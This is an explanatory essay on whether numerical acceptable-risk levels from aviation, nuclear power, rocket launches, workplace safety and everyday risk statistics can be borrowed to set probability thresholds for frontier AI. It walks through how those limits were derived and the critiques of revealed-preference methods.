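# Can acceptable-risk levels from other domains set numerical risk thresholds for AI?

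## What is a numerical risk threshold, and why would anyone borrow one for AI?

A numerical risk threshold is a limit that a regulator or company sets in advance on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Aviation has many of them. To get a new turbine engine certified by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a manufacturer must analyze every failure it can reasonably expect and estimate how often the dangerous ones will happen. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards* (2007) lists an engine that can't be shut down as a hazardous effect. Under the rule, as reproduced on the website LegalFix, hazardous engine effects may be no more frequent than a range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per engine flight hour, or between one in ten million and one in a billion.

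The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) also have safety policies, but of a different kind. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They found lists of model abilities, for example in cyberattacks or biological weapons work, that require the company to have extra safeguards in place, but no clear limit on how likely a harm the company was willing to accept.

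Some researchers and campaigners would fill that gap with a number from aviation, nuclear power, or the risks people run when they drive or go to work. Others reply that the level of risk people accept in one activity is no evidence about what level is acceptable in another with different benefits, victims and alternatives.

### Likelihood and severity

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A threshold therefore needs to specify both, and many regulators set a separate probability limit for each of several levels of severity. For the systems on board an airliner, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) makes the limit a hundred times stricter with each step up in severity. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins may have an average probability of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ if the failure could seriously injure or kill a small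 number of people, and 10⁻⁹ if it would kill many, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

Writers on AI tend to quote the one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) figure, which comes from FAA guidance that lacks the force of law. The binding rule for airliner systems, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", so rare that nobody anticipates it in the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type, but gives no number. In the guidance, the FAA treats meeting the number as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. Regardless of probability, no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

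### One person, or many at once

Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills one particular person. Societal risk is the yearly probability that a single event kills at least a given number of people. Two activities can pose the same individual risk but very different societal risks. For example, a town of 1,000 people might lie below a dam that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of bursting and drowning everyone. Another town of 1,000 might have no dam but a bad road, which kills residents one at a time and gives each of them the same one-in-a-million chance of death each year. Both towns have the same individual risk and the same average number of deaths per year. But the yearly chance of losing 1,000 people in one event is one in a million in the town below the dam and practically zero in the town with the bad road.

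To limit societal risk, regulators can draw an F-N line. The graph has the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency, F, of events that kill N or more people on the vertical one. The line is the limit, and an activity has to stay below it at every point. Here are three points on an invented line, with invented estimates for a chemical plant:

| Deaths in one event | Limit per year | Estimate for the plant |
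|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

The plant passes at 10 and 100 deaths but fails at 1,000, where its accidents are about three times too frequent. On this line, an event that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. A regulator who thinks that one disaster with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 separate deaths can draw a steeper line, but that is a value judgement that engineering can't settle. Much of the worry about frontier AI is about events at the far right of such a graph (engineered pandemics, loss of control over AI systems), so the slope matters a great deal when extending an existing line to AI.

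### What a limit has to spell out

Whoever writes a threshold has to decide which harms count. The FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. An aircraft with fifty such conditions, each exactly at the limit and independent of the others, would have a combined probability of about one in twenty million per flight hour. The calculation also leaves out mistakes by crews or mechanics, because the FAA does not think anyone can yet put usable probabilities on them. Evacuation equipment is exempt because the agency could not define scenarios to test it against. Anyone who applies the FAA's figure to AI as if it were a passenger's chance of dying has therefore changed its meaning.

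A numerical threshold also needs a period and a unit of exposure. Aviation limits are per flight hour; other common units are the reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) and the person-year. Converting between them requires knowing how much of the activity takes place. If a type of aircraft flies ten million hours a year, a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening somewhere in the fleet that year. The natural unit for AI is not obvious; it could be an hour of use, a model, a company or a calendar year. The choice affects how strict a limit is. With a hundred models in service, a limit of one in a million per model per year permits a worldwide risk of about one in ten thousand per year.

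A limit can cover total risk or only marginal risk, which is the risk an AI system adds to what would exist without it. The distinction hardly matters in aviation, since nobody would die in an air crash if there were no aircraft. It matters for AI because criminals attacked computer networks before language models existed, and terrorists have sought biological weapons without AI's help. Koessler and colleagues therefore phrase their example threshold as an increase, saying that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Elsewhere they imagine a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon, which could mean a relative increase or one in percentage points. If the risk without the system is 1% a year, a relative increase would raise it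 to 1.0001%, while an increase in percentage points would raise it to 1.01%, adding a hundred times more risk. They also don't specify the period over which the increase is measured.

### Rocket launches: the same risk, a different number

US rules for commercial rockets show how much these decisions affect the number. The FAA limits collective risk, which is the expected number of casualties among the public (each possible number multiplied by its probability, then summed). This measure is cruder than an F-N line because an expected 1 in 10,000 casualties could mean a 1-in-10,000 chance of hurting one person or a one-in-a-million chance of hurting a hundred. The old limit was 30 in a million for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic releases, and a blast wave felt far from the explosion. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these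 with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together.

The FAA replaced three separate limits of 30 in a million, one for each launch hazard, with a single limit of 100 in a million. Comparing only the headline figures, 30 and 100, overstates the increase for a launch with all three hazards, because its combined limit rose by about a ninth, from 90 to 100. For a rocket whose only real danger is debris, the limit did more than triple.

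Rounding changed the limit again. The FAA now states it to one significant figure, so an estimate of 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. ACTA, one of the firms that commented on the draft, objected that this put the limit 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA answered that nobody can estimate launch risk finely enough for the difference to be meaningful. It noted that for a single launch of the well-tried Delta II rocket, valid methods gave average failure probabilities from under 2% to over 4%. This is a good argument about precision, but it doesn't refute ACTA's arithmetic, and the FAA itself listed as a benefit of the change that operators with estimates between 90 and 149 in a million would no longer need waivers.

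A risk threshold also depends on which parts of an activity it covers and who is exposed. Orbital launch and re-entry now have separate risk budgets, whereas a single limit used to cover both phases of some missions. According to the eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the launch budget covers the period from liftoff to orbital insertion. Neither budget includes the risk from a spacecraft that fails in orbit and later falls back out of control, because Congress lets the FAA license only deliberate re-entries. The limit for people who work at neighbouring launch operations is 2 in 10,000, twice the limit for the rest of the public, according to the text of the current rule on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal regulations.

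### Tolerable and broadly acceptable

Many regulators use two limits instead of one. In the British nuclear industry, an example given by Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Broadly acceptable means so low that regulators normally ask for no further reduction. A risk between the two limits is tolerable, which means people put up with it for the sake of a benefit, provided the operator keeps it under control and reduces it where practicable.

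The test for "where practicable" is ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The idea goes back to a 1949 British court case, Edwards v. National Coal Board. The word "grossly" makes the test stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a filter costs £3 million and will prevent one death over the life of a plant, and the regulator values a prevented death at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the filter, but ALARP would probably require it, because the cost is only one and a half times the benefit. If the filter cost £200 million, ALARP would not require it. Regulators and courts have never agreed on a fixed ratio, so where the duty ends between those sums is a matter of judgement. Critics complain about this vagueness,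 and some add that ALARP leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

One in ten thousand is the highest risk British nuclear regulators will allow, but an operator at half that level must still look for improvements and pay for the reasonable ones. An AI developer that copied the limit without this duty would be using the same number as the nuclear industry but working to a much weaker standard.

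### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

AI policy also uses two alternatives to risk thresholds that are easier to check. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, above which a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk and its provider has extra duties. A capability threshold is a level of model capability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Both are proxies for risk, and compute is the less direct one. Capability is still an imperfect proxy, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared. The terms can mislead, since OpenAI in 2023 used "risk thresholds" to mean levels of capability.

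Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive their capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company would first set a risk threshold. It would then build a risk model, which maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would cross the threshold unless safeguards reduced it. That level would become the capability threshold against which the company tests its models. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought companies were mostly asking whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so.

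Their case for having a risk threshold at all is partly about incentives. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find the estimated risk acceptable once it sees the estimate, and a limit set beforehand makes that harder. A common unit such as expected deaths also lets a company treat cyber risks and biological risks alike. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a hard limit creates an incentive to produce low ones. So they recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

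### Where the number could come from

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to choose the level. They name three trade-offs in that choice: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these. A cost-benefit analysis would address the trade-offs directly. Borrowing avoids addressing them directly, either by copying another industry's level or by using revealed preferences, which means inferring what people accept from what they do. Borrowing is appealing because a cost-benefit analysis of frontier AI needs reliable estimates of benefits and harms, which nobody has. A borrowed number already exists, has usually been through some public debate, and was not invented by the company that now has to meet it.

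Regulators often borrow risk limits from one another. The FAA took its original launch limits mainly from the US Air Force, and followed the Air Force and NASA when it later changed them. Slides from the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, dated 2014, recommend that launches add only a reasonable fraction of the risk that other transport already poses to bystanders, and that their yearly collective risk to people on the ground be three times lower than conventional aviation's. However, these limits are borrowed between fairly similar risks, since a falling rocket stage and a falling aircraft harm people on the ground in much the same way.

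Borrowing a threshold from another industry is harder to justify for AI. At the AI Action Summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, brought people from the nuclear and aviation industries together with AI developers to discuss the idea. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* covers that part of the discussion under the heading "Beware the analogy". Some participants pointed out that frontier systems are new and constantly changing, with few past incidents to learn from, and that they are general-purpose, which makes it hard to list what could go wrong. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair answer to the point about novelty, but a weaker answer to the point about general purpose, since an AI model has many more uses than a power reactor.

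A risk level from another domain can justify one for AI only if four conditions hold. People must actually accept that level, rather than tolerate it because they have no choice. The number must keep its meaning when the harm, the period and the unit of exposure change. The people at risk from AI must share in its benefits much as passengers benefit from flying or households from electricity. And someone must be able to tell whether an AI system meets the limit.

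## Do the risks people run in everyday life show what risk is acceptable?

The best-known attempt to work out acceptable risk from behaviour is a 1969 paper in *Science* by Chauncey Starr, an engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles. Starr thought that societies reach a rough balance between a technology's benefits and dangers through years of trial and error. If he was right, accident statistics show how much risk people accept, and how much more they accept when the benefits are greater.

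### Starr's graphs

Starr measured risk as deaths per person-hour of exposure to an activity. He chose hours rather than years because he thought they better matched how people decide whether to do something. He measured benefit in dollars per person per year. For activities people choose, such as hunting and skiing, he used the average amount a participant spent. For activities they can't easily avoid, he estimated how much the activity added to their income.

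He plotted risk against benefit and found that the risk people accepted seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous. People also seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones.

Starr also suggested that people use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick. More and more Americans took up driving as it became safer, and its risk levelled off slightly below that of disease. About 9 in 1,000 Americans died each year from all causes, mostly disease, according to Regulation's *A Review of the Record* (1986). Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year puts the yardstick at about one in a million per hour.

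The thousandfold factor would matter most for AI, because few of the people a frontier system could harm would have chosen to take the risk. A regulator could set a limit by dividing the risk of skiing by a thousand. But Starr's involuntary group included only motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Many people would call driving voluntary, and moving just one activity to the other group could change the factor a great deal.

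Starr also applied his approach to nuclear power. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and Nobel laureate who wrote a newspaper column, described and criticized the calculation in January 1970. Starr counted four deaths a year for each large conventional power station. If the public accepts this, and a nuclear accident would cause ten fatal cancers, a nuclear plant could have an accident every two and a half years without causing more deaths per year than a conventional one. Its owners would need it to last at least thirty years to recover their investment, so their financial interest would set a stricter limit than public safety. Lederberg replied that an accident every thirty years would still leave him worried about radiation. He added that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and that a count of deaths left out harm to fetuses and genes.

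Starr (1970) replied that Lederberg had misread him. He said he had described the historical balance between benefit and risk, and had not advocated nuclear power or a standard for society to follow. He called the analysis approximate and exploratory, and said that examining deaths was only the first phase of a fuller study. Using the thousandfold factor as a safety standard therefore goes beyond what Starr claimed.

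### The same data, reanalysed

The factor isn't well supported even as a description. Otway and Cohen (1975) re-examined Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* because they worried that other researchers were treating his formulas almost as laws of behaviour.

Starr's evidence for the third-power relationship began with miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their hourly pay. Otway and Cohen pointed out that most of a miner's pay doesn't compensate for danger, since people in safe jobs are paid too. They subtracted $2.00 an hour, roughly what basic work in coal mining paid in 1967, and found that accident rates rose in a nearly straight line with the remaining pay.

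Subtracting a constant matters this much because it changes the proportions. Suppose one miner earns $2.50 an hour and another earns $3.00 and runs twice the risk. The second miner's total pay is only 20% higher, so risk seems to rise with nearly the fourth power of pay. But his pay above the $2.00 base is twice as high, so risk rises in direct proportion to the extra pay.

Otway and Cohen's correction attributes a third of a $3.00 wage to danger, but they also cite pay manuals in which job hazards account for at most 10% of industrial wages. Miners' pay also depends on things other than danger. Larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones and had fewer accidents, the opposite of what Starr's theory predicts. When Connolly and Mazur added data from more states and other kinds of mining, they saw no justification for a third-power relationship or any other.

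For the wider set of activities, Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's own points by computer. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. They left out natural hazards, which Starr had placed arbitrarily on the graph because he had assigned them no benefit, and this left only three points in the involuntary group. They acknowledged that three points don't really justify a fitted curve, and said they had used one only to test Starr's claim impartially.

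The two curves cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk changes with the level of benefit. With those exponents, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 18 each time the benefit doubles. A thousandfold gap at one level of benefit would disappear at a level about five times higher.

The result also depends on how one values the benefits. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the electricity, gas and sanitary services industries, and got about $100 even when they attributed all of it to electricity. They didn't claim that either figure was correct. But if acceptable risk rises with the third power of benefit, a tenfold error in the benefit becomes a thousandfold error in the acceptable risk, which is as large as the supposed difference between voluntary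 and involuntary activities.

They were also unconvinced by the disease yardstick. While participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, Americans' disposable income grew about fourfold after inflation. People may have driven more because they could afford cars, regardless of how the death rate changed.

Otway and Cohen accepted mostly the qualitative parts of Starr's work. They still thought that people accept more risk when they have some control over the outcome and can stay away if they want to, and that the benefit people see in an activity is somehow related to the risk they will accept. But they doubted that any simple formula describes either relationship, and without a formula Starr's work can't supply a number for AI.

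### Asking people directly

The main alternative to statistics is to ask people what risks they would accept (their expressed preferences). In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues put Starr's question to 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. The participants judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, and whether each was already safe enough. If it wasn't, they said how many times safer it would have to be.

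Participants saw little relationship between how risky an activity was and how much good it did. They also thought that most of the existing risks were too high, which is a serious problem for Starr's method because it assumes that people have come to accept the levels they live with. The risk levels that participants called acceptable did rise with the benefit. This partly supports Starr's idea of a trade-off, but only for the risks people consider acceptable and not for existing risks.

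Participants also rated the risks on nine characteristics, including whether people run the risk voluntarily, how well they understand it, how soon it takes effect, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. The ratings were so strongly correlated that two dimensions captured most of the differences. One ran roughly from familiar, voluntary risks to new, involuntary and poorly understood ones, and the other mainly reflected how likely an accident was to be fatal. Together with perceived benefit, these dimensions predicted the level of risk participants called acceptable well. Participants wanted stricter limits on new, involuntary risks than on familiar, voluntary ones with the same benefit.

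Starr singled out voluntariness, but the activities people choose also tend to be familiar and under their control. His data can't show which of these leads people to accept more risk. If the pattern from 1978 extends to frontier AI, people would want a strict limit, since the technology is new, poorly understood and hard for bystanders to avoid.

But 76 members of one civic group are not a representative sample of the public. They also didn't have to pay higher fares or give up a car for the extra safety they asked for, and some might have accepted less safety if they had.

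### Micromorts and tables of daily risks

Tables of everyday risks often use the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. The decision analyst Ronald Howard coined the term. In 1979, the physicist Richard Wilson published a list of activities that each carry this risk, including smoking 1.4 cigarettes, travelling 300 miles by car and flying 1,000 miles by jet. Regulators sometimes use everyday risks as reference points too.

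The ranking of activities in these tables can depend on the unit. On Wilson's figures, which predate large improvements in air safety, a mile by car was more than three times as dangerous as a mile by jet. But if the car went at 50 miles an hour and the jet at 500, the driver took six hours to accumulate one micromort and the air passenger only two, so an hour in the air was three times as dangerous as an hour on the road. A traveller choosing how to get to another city should care about risk per mile. Starr used risk per hour, and would have ranked flying as more dangerous than driving.

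The level of risk people seem to accept also depends on the period over which it is measured. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* describes how Slovic hoped to persuade more Americans to wear seat belts. The chance of dying on any one car trip was about one in four million, or a quarter of a micromort, which is less than the risk from a year of mowing the lawn. Over a lifetime of about 50,000 trips, around one person in 140 died in a car accident, which is about 7,000 micromorts. (These figures are not quite consistent, because 50,000 trips at one in four million each would kill one person in 80.) A driver might be unconcerned by a quarter of a micromort but alarmed by 7,000, even though the larger figure is just the risk of each trip added up over a lifetime, so it isn't clear which risk he accepts when he gets into the car.

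Everyday risk figures are also averages over very different people. The yearly death risk of 9 in 1,000 from *A Review of the Record* mixes students with people in their nineties. The article observes that most people are young and have a below-average chance of dying, so its claim that such averages understate the risk for most individuals seems to be a slip. It also points out that someone who goes hang gliding for ten hours a year doesn't run ten times the risk of someone who goes for one hour, because pilots get better at avoiding accidents with practice. A risk per hour taken from one group may therefore be quite wrong for another.

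### From "accepted" to "acceptable"

Even a perfect table of everyday risks would show only which risks people run. We can infer that people find those risks acceptable only if we assume that they understood the risks and had a reasonable alternative.

People often didn't know what risks they were running. A smoker in 1930 who had never heard that cigarettes cause lung cancer didn't accept any particular chance of getting it. Otway and Cohen argued more generally that accident records reflect the actual risks, whereas people make decisions based on the risks they perceive, and are bad at estimating the actual ones.

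Other people know about a risk but cannot avoid it. Lederberg was happy to pay for safe wiring and well-kept appliances at home, and he thought the price of this extra safety was some indication of what electrical risk was worth to him. He could buy no comparable protection from a nuclear accident, and was not sure where he could emigrate. Starr replied, correctly, that household safety is irrelevant to a comparison of power stations, because people use electricity at home in the same way whichever kind of station produces it. But he agreed that Lederberg's point was relevant to the difference between voluntary and involuntary exposure. For the same reason, Lederberg's point is evidence against assuming that people accept every risk they live with.

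Poverty limits choice too. If a man takes a dangerous job in a mine because he can't otherwise pay the rent, his decision shows that the job was better than his alternatives, not that he thinks the mine is safe enough. He might leave for a safer job as soon as he had some savings, and the risk he "accepted" would fall even though his attitude to danger hadn't changed. A risk limit based on his behaviour would partly reflect how poor he was.

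People are not very consistent either. In *On Markets for Risk*, Sagoff describes warning signs on a Washington bus that could have suggested to an outsider that Americans feared traffic accidents more than anything else. Yet the same Americans didn't wear seat belts in their own cars. Most of them do now, after states made belts compulsory. If their earlier behaviour revealed an acceptable level of traffic risk, it is hard to explain why so many voters and legislators then worked to reduce it.

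An unsigned *Note on Starr's analysis*, archived with the correspondence between Lederberg and Starr, splits the burden of an activity into the money people pay and the value they put on the danger. The writer saw no logical reason why the two should go together, as Starr seemed to assume. Some people also enjoy danger as part of the thrill, so it isn't purely a burden. The writer also questioned whether all knives should count as one activity. Grouping kitchen knives with hunting knives, or careful drivers with drunk ones, produces an average risk that hardly anyone has chosen.

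Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues later developed a more general objection. Their guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), became the book *Acceptable Risk*. The book's central argument is that people choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, rather than accepting risks as such. For example, a driver may keep an old car with weak brakes because a better one costs too much. If a garage then offers to fix the brakes for $20, the same risk is no longer acceptable to her, because she now has a cheaper way to avoid it, even though the danger and her values haven't changed.

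On this view, a level of risk is acceptable only relative to the alternatives, so it can't be carried from one decision to another without checking what they are. In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed the psychology, sociology and politics of the subject and also doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold. They were more hopeful about using surveys to measure the benefits that people see.

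### The evidence from wages

Many economists would say that people's choices, however imperfect, are still useful evidence, because they involve real trade-offs and the person choosing bears the consequences. According to an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, each of us can reach any level of perceived risk of injury by choosing between more and less dangerous goods and activities. This seems fair for someone deciding whether to go skiing, but it doesn't apply to a danger that other people create and nobody can opt out of.

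The best case for revealed preferences probably comes from studies of wages. In *The Value of Saving a Life*, Thaler and Rosen took the value of a life to be the amount members of society would pay to save one, and looked for this amount in the labour market. Studies of this kind compare the pay of people in more and less dangerous jobs, using statistics to adjust for other differences, such as education and experience. The remaining pay difference is an estimate of what workers charge for the extra danger.

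Suppose that 10,000 workers each face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year and get $1,000 more for it. On average, one of them will die from the extra risk, and together they receive $10 million. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It measures the rate at which the workers trade small risks for money, and doesn't imply that any of them would agree to die for that amount.

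There is good reason to think that workers trade safety for pay. A Cato Institute article reports that they get considerable extra pay for the job hazards they perceive. The economist W. Kip Viscusi considers labour-market estimates of this trade-off a useful reference point for regulators, whose rules often cost far more per life saved than workers' own choices would justify.

But the estimates are reliable only if workers know the dangers and can change jobs. They also depend on separating danger from everything else that affects pay, which is difficult when bigger employers are safer and also pay more, as with the coal mines. People who mind danger least are the most likely to take dangerous jobs, so their wages may understate what others would demand for the same risk. The second Cato article accepts some of these objections. It says completely deregulating health and safety may not be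 ideal, and proposes that agencies look for cases where bad information keeps people from making good trade-offs.

A larger problem is that wage studies measure how much money people want for running a risk, which doesn't settle what level of risk is acceptable. The workers above want $1,000 a year to run a 1-in-10,000 risk. If their employer could remove the danger with a $50 guard rail, the risk is too high by their own standard. If removing it would cost $100,000 per worker, they would rather have the $1,000. Only the cost of safety differs between the two cases. So even if the wage evidence is sound, it supports weighing costs against benefits in each case rather than copying the 1 in 10,000. The workers also receive the $1,000 themselves, whereas people exposed to someone else's technology may get nothing.

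### Which comparisons do people find fair?

Comparing a new risk with an everyday one may still be useful for explaining how large it is. Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic observe in *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, a chapter of their manual for chemical plant managers, that most people have a solid grasp of how long three feet is but not of how large a lifetime risk of 0.047 is.

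The manual ranks comparisons by how likely a wary audience is to find them legitimate. The examples here are invented:

| Rank | What the manager compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | The same risk at another time, or with an official standard | "The risk is half what it was last year" |
| 2 | Alternatives, or the same risk in other places | "The new filter would cut the risk by more than a taller chimney" |
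| 3 | One source of a harm with all sources of it | "The plant causes 1% of local asthma attacks" |
| 4 | The risk with its cost or benefit, or with other causes of the same disease | "Radon causes more lung cancer than we do" |
| 5 (worst) | Unrelated risks | "Driving to work is more dangerous" |

Tables of daily risks make the comparison at the bottom the easiest to draw. Covello, Sandman and Slovic thought people would rarely respond well to it, because it sounds like an attempt to persuade them to tolerate the plant. Residents can reply that they chose to drive and that driving gets them to work. Critics make much the same objection to borrowing a risk level for AI.

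The ranking rested largely on professional judgement. *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (Roth, Morgan and colleagues, 1990) tested it by showing 14 of the manual's example statements to four diverse groups of people and asking how acceptable each one was. The answers did not correlate with the ranking. A comment on the study, *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990), concluded from this that people who write about risk should test their messages, because they can't accurately predict how an audience will interpret them.

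The experiment weakens the claim that people always resent comparisons with unrelated risks. It does not show that those comparisons justify a risk, because the participants were judging statements rather than the risk itself. A resident could think it fair for the manager to mention the dangers of driving and still want the plant to close.

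## Where do the limits in aviation, nuclear power and other industries come from?

A regulator's limit seems to be better evidence of what a society accepts than a table of everyday risks, because a public body chose the limit deliberately and has to defend it. How much better depends on whether the regulator weighed the activity's dangers against its benefits or just required the industry to do no worse than its accident rate at the time.

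### Aviation: dividing up an accident rate

The limit of one in a billion for airliner systems goes back to the certification of Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner. According to an appendix to the FAA's guidance, the British Civil Aviation Authority in the 1960s put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of those accidents. It concluded that Concorde's systems should cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

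This limit covered all catastrophic system failures together. The authority set no number for any one of them, because it held that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure was. But analysing every hazard on the aircraft to show that the total stayed below 10⁻⁷ turned out to be onerous and somewhat impractical. So the authority assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

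10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour × 0.1 caused by systems ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The first number describes how safe flying already was, the second is a rough guess about causes, and the third made the paperwork manageable. The only value judgement is the implicit one that a new aircraft should be no more dangerous than existing ones. Nobody had to decide how much danger passengers ought to accept. The limit also depends on the third number. If the authority had assumed 1,000 failure conditions, the limit would be one in ten billion, but aircraft would be no safer overall.

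The FAA adopted the substance of the British system in 1982 and aligned its guidance with Europe's later in the decade. The 2024 edition still uses Concorde's values. The FAA keeps them because, it says, experience in service has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable. This is a better argument than the original arithmetic, but it supports the whole method, including backup systems and engineering judgement, rather than the number alone. The FAA says the values are not its goals or expectations for accident rates. It may also accept a calculated probability above 10⁻⁹ if it is within a factor of three.

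Some failures matter only during one phase of a flight, such as landing. When the FAA applies the per-flight-hour limit to these failures, it divides the probability for the whole flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts. Suppose a fault has a 5-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash at each landing. The FAA counts this as 5 in a billion per hour, which fails. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the risk would be 0.5 in a billion per hour, which would pass, but the FAA doesn't allow this averaging.

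The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to apply the same 10⁻⁹ limit to certain electric vertical-takeoff aircraft that will carry passengers over congested areas. The federation's derivation of that limit uses the 100 failure conditions of a typical large aircraft. If an air taxi has only 20, applying the same limit to each condition makes the permitted total five times lower than an airliner's. That may be sensible, but it results from the number of failure conditions, not from a judgment about how safe air taxis should be.

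### US nuclear power: a small fraction of other risks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set two goals in its 1983 policy by comparing nuclear power with the other risks people face. The first is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The second is that their risk to society should be no greater than that of viable competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

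The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) explains how the NRC turned the first goal into a number. Ehrhart, Brooks and colleagues wrote this survey of risk limits at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The NRC interpreted "no significant risk" to mean that reactor accidents should add at most 0.1% to the risk of prompt death from other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit was 5 in ten million (5 × 10⁻⁷) per person per year. The NRC also applied the 0.1% to cancer, which killed about 2 in 1,000 Americans each year, giving a limit of 2 in a million per year.

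A regulator can use this method before a technology has had any accidents, which is an advantage over Concorde's method. But accident statistics can't show that 0.1% is the right fraction, and a person would be no more likely to notice an extra 1% than an extra 0.1%. Choosing what to compare the risk with also takes judgement, as the Federal Railroad Administration notes in its survey.

Taken literally, the rule has odd consequences. If better cars halved the number of accidental deaths, reactors would have to become twice as safe, even if attitudes to nuclear power hadn't changed. A person who lived near 100 hazardous plants, each adding 0.1%, would have a 10% higher risk of accidental death even though every plant complied.

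The comparison with other ways of generating electricity depends on what people would have instead of the reactor. Fischhoff and his colleagues thought any decision about acceptable risk had to take such alternatives into account. A reactor might easily pass this test where the alternative is a dirty coal plant and fail it where the alternative is a wind farm, while the 0.1% rule gives the same result in both places.

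Nuclear regulators also use limits on damage to the reactor core, which are easy to confuse with limits on deaths. The American figure is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Behrens and Özcan call it a requirement in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of safety regulation in four industries for the think tank International Center for Future Generations. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's survey, it is an objective, whereas Finland and France impose a binding limit of 1 in 100,000.

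Core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone outside the plant. A reactor that just meets the American figure would also meet the limit of 5 in ten million for a particular neighbour if no more than one core-damage accident in 200 killed him. So the figure shouldn't be read as the nuclear industry accepting a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing the people next door. The figure is also less strict than it sounds when there are many reactors. A fleet of 400, each with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of core damage, would have about one such accident every 25 years.

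### Britain: what dangerous industries could manage

In the late 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, also developed its framework for nuclear power stations first, and later extended it to all risks at work. The framework draws on principles from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

The highest risk that HSE regards as tolerable for workers is a 1-in-1,000 chance of death per year. This was roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary occupations, such as mining, so those industries could already meet the limit. HSE set the limit for members of the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, because other people impose the risk on them. That was about the average chance of dying in a road accident. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable because it adds almost nothing to a person's yearly chance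 of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 when averaged over a lifetime.

These limits share some of the problems with revealed preferences, since HSE set its limit for workers by assuming that the risk miners put up with is tolerable. HSE made the limit for the public ten times lower to account for the difference between voluntary and involuntary risks, as Starr had argued for, but Starr estimated that difference at a thousandfold. HSE didn't derive its factor of ten from data on what the public would accept.

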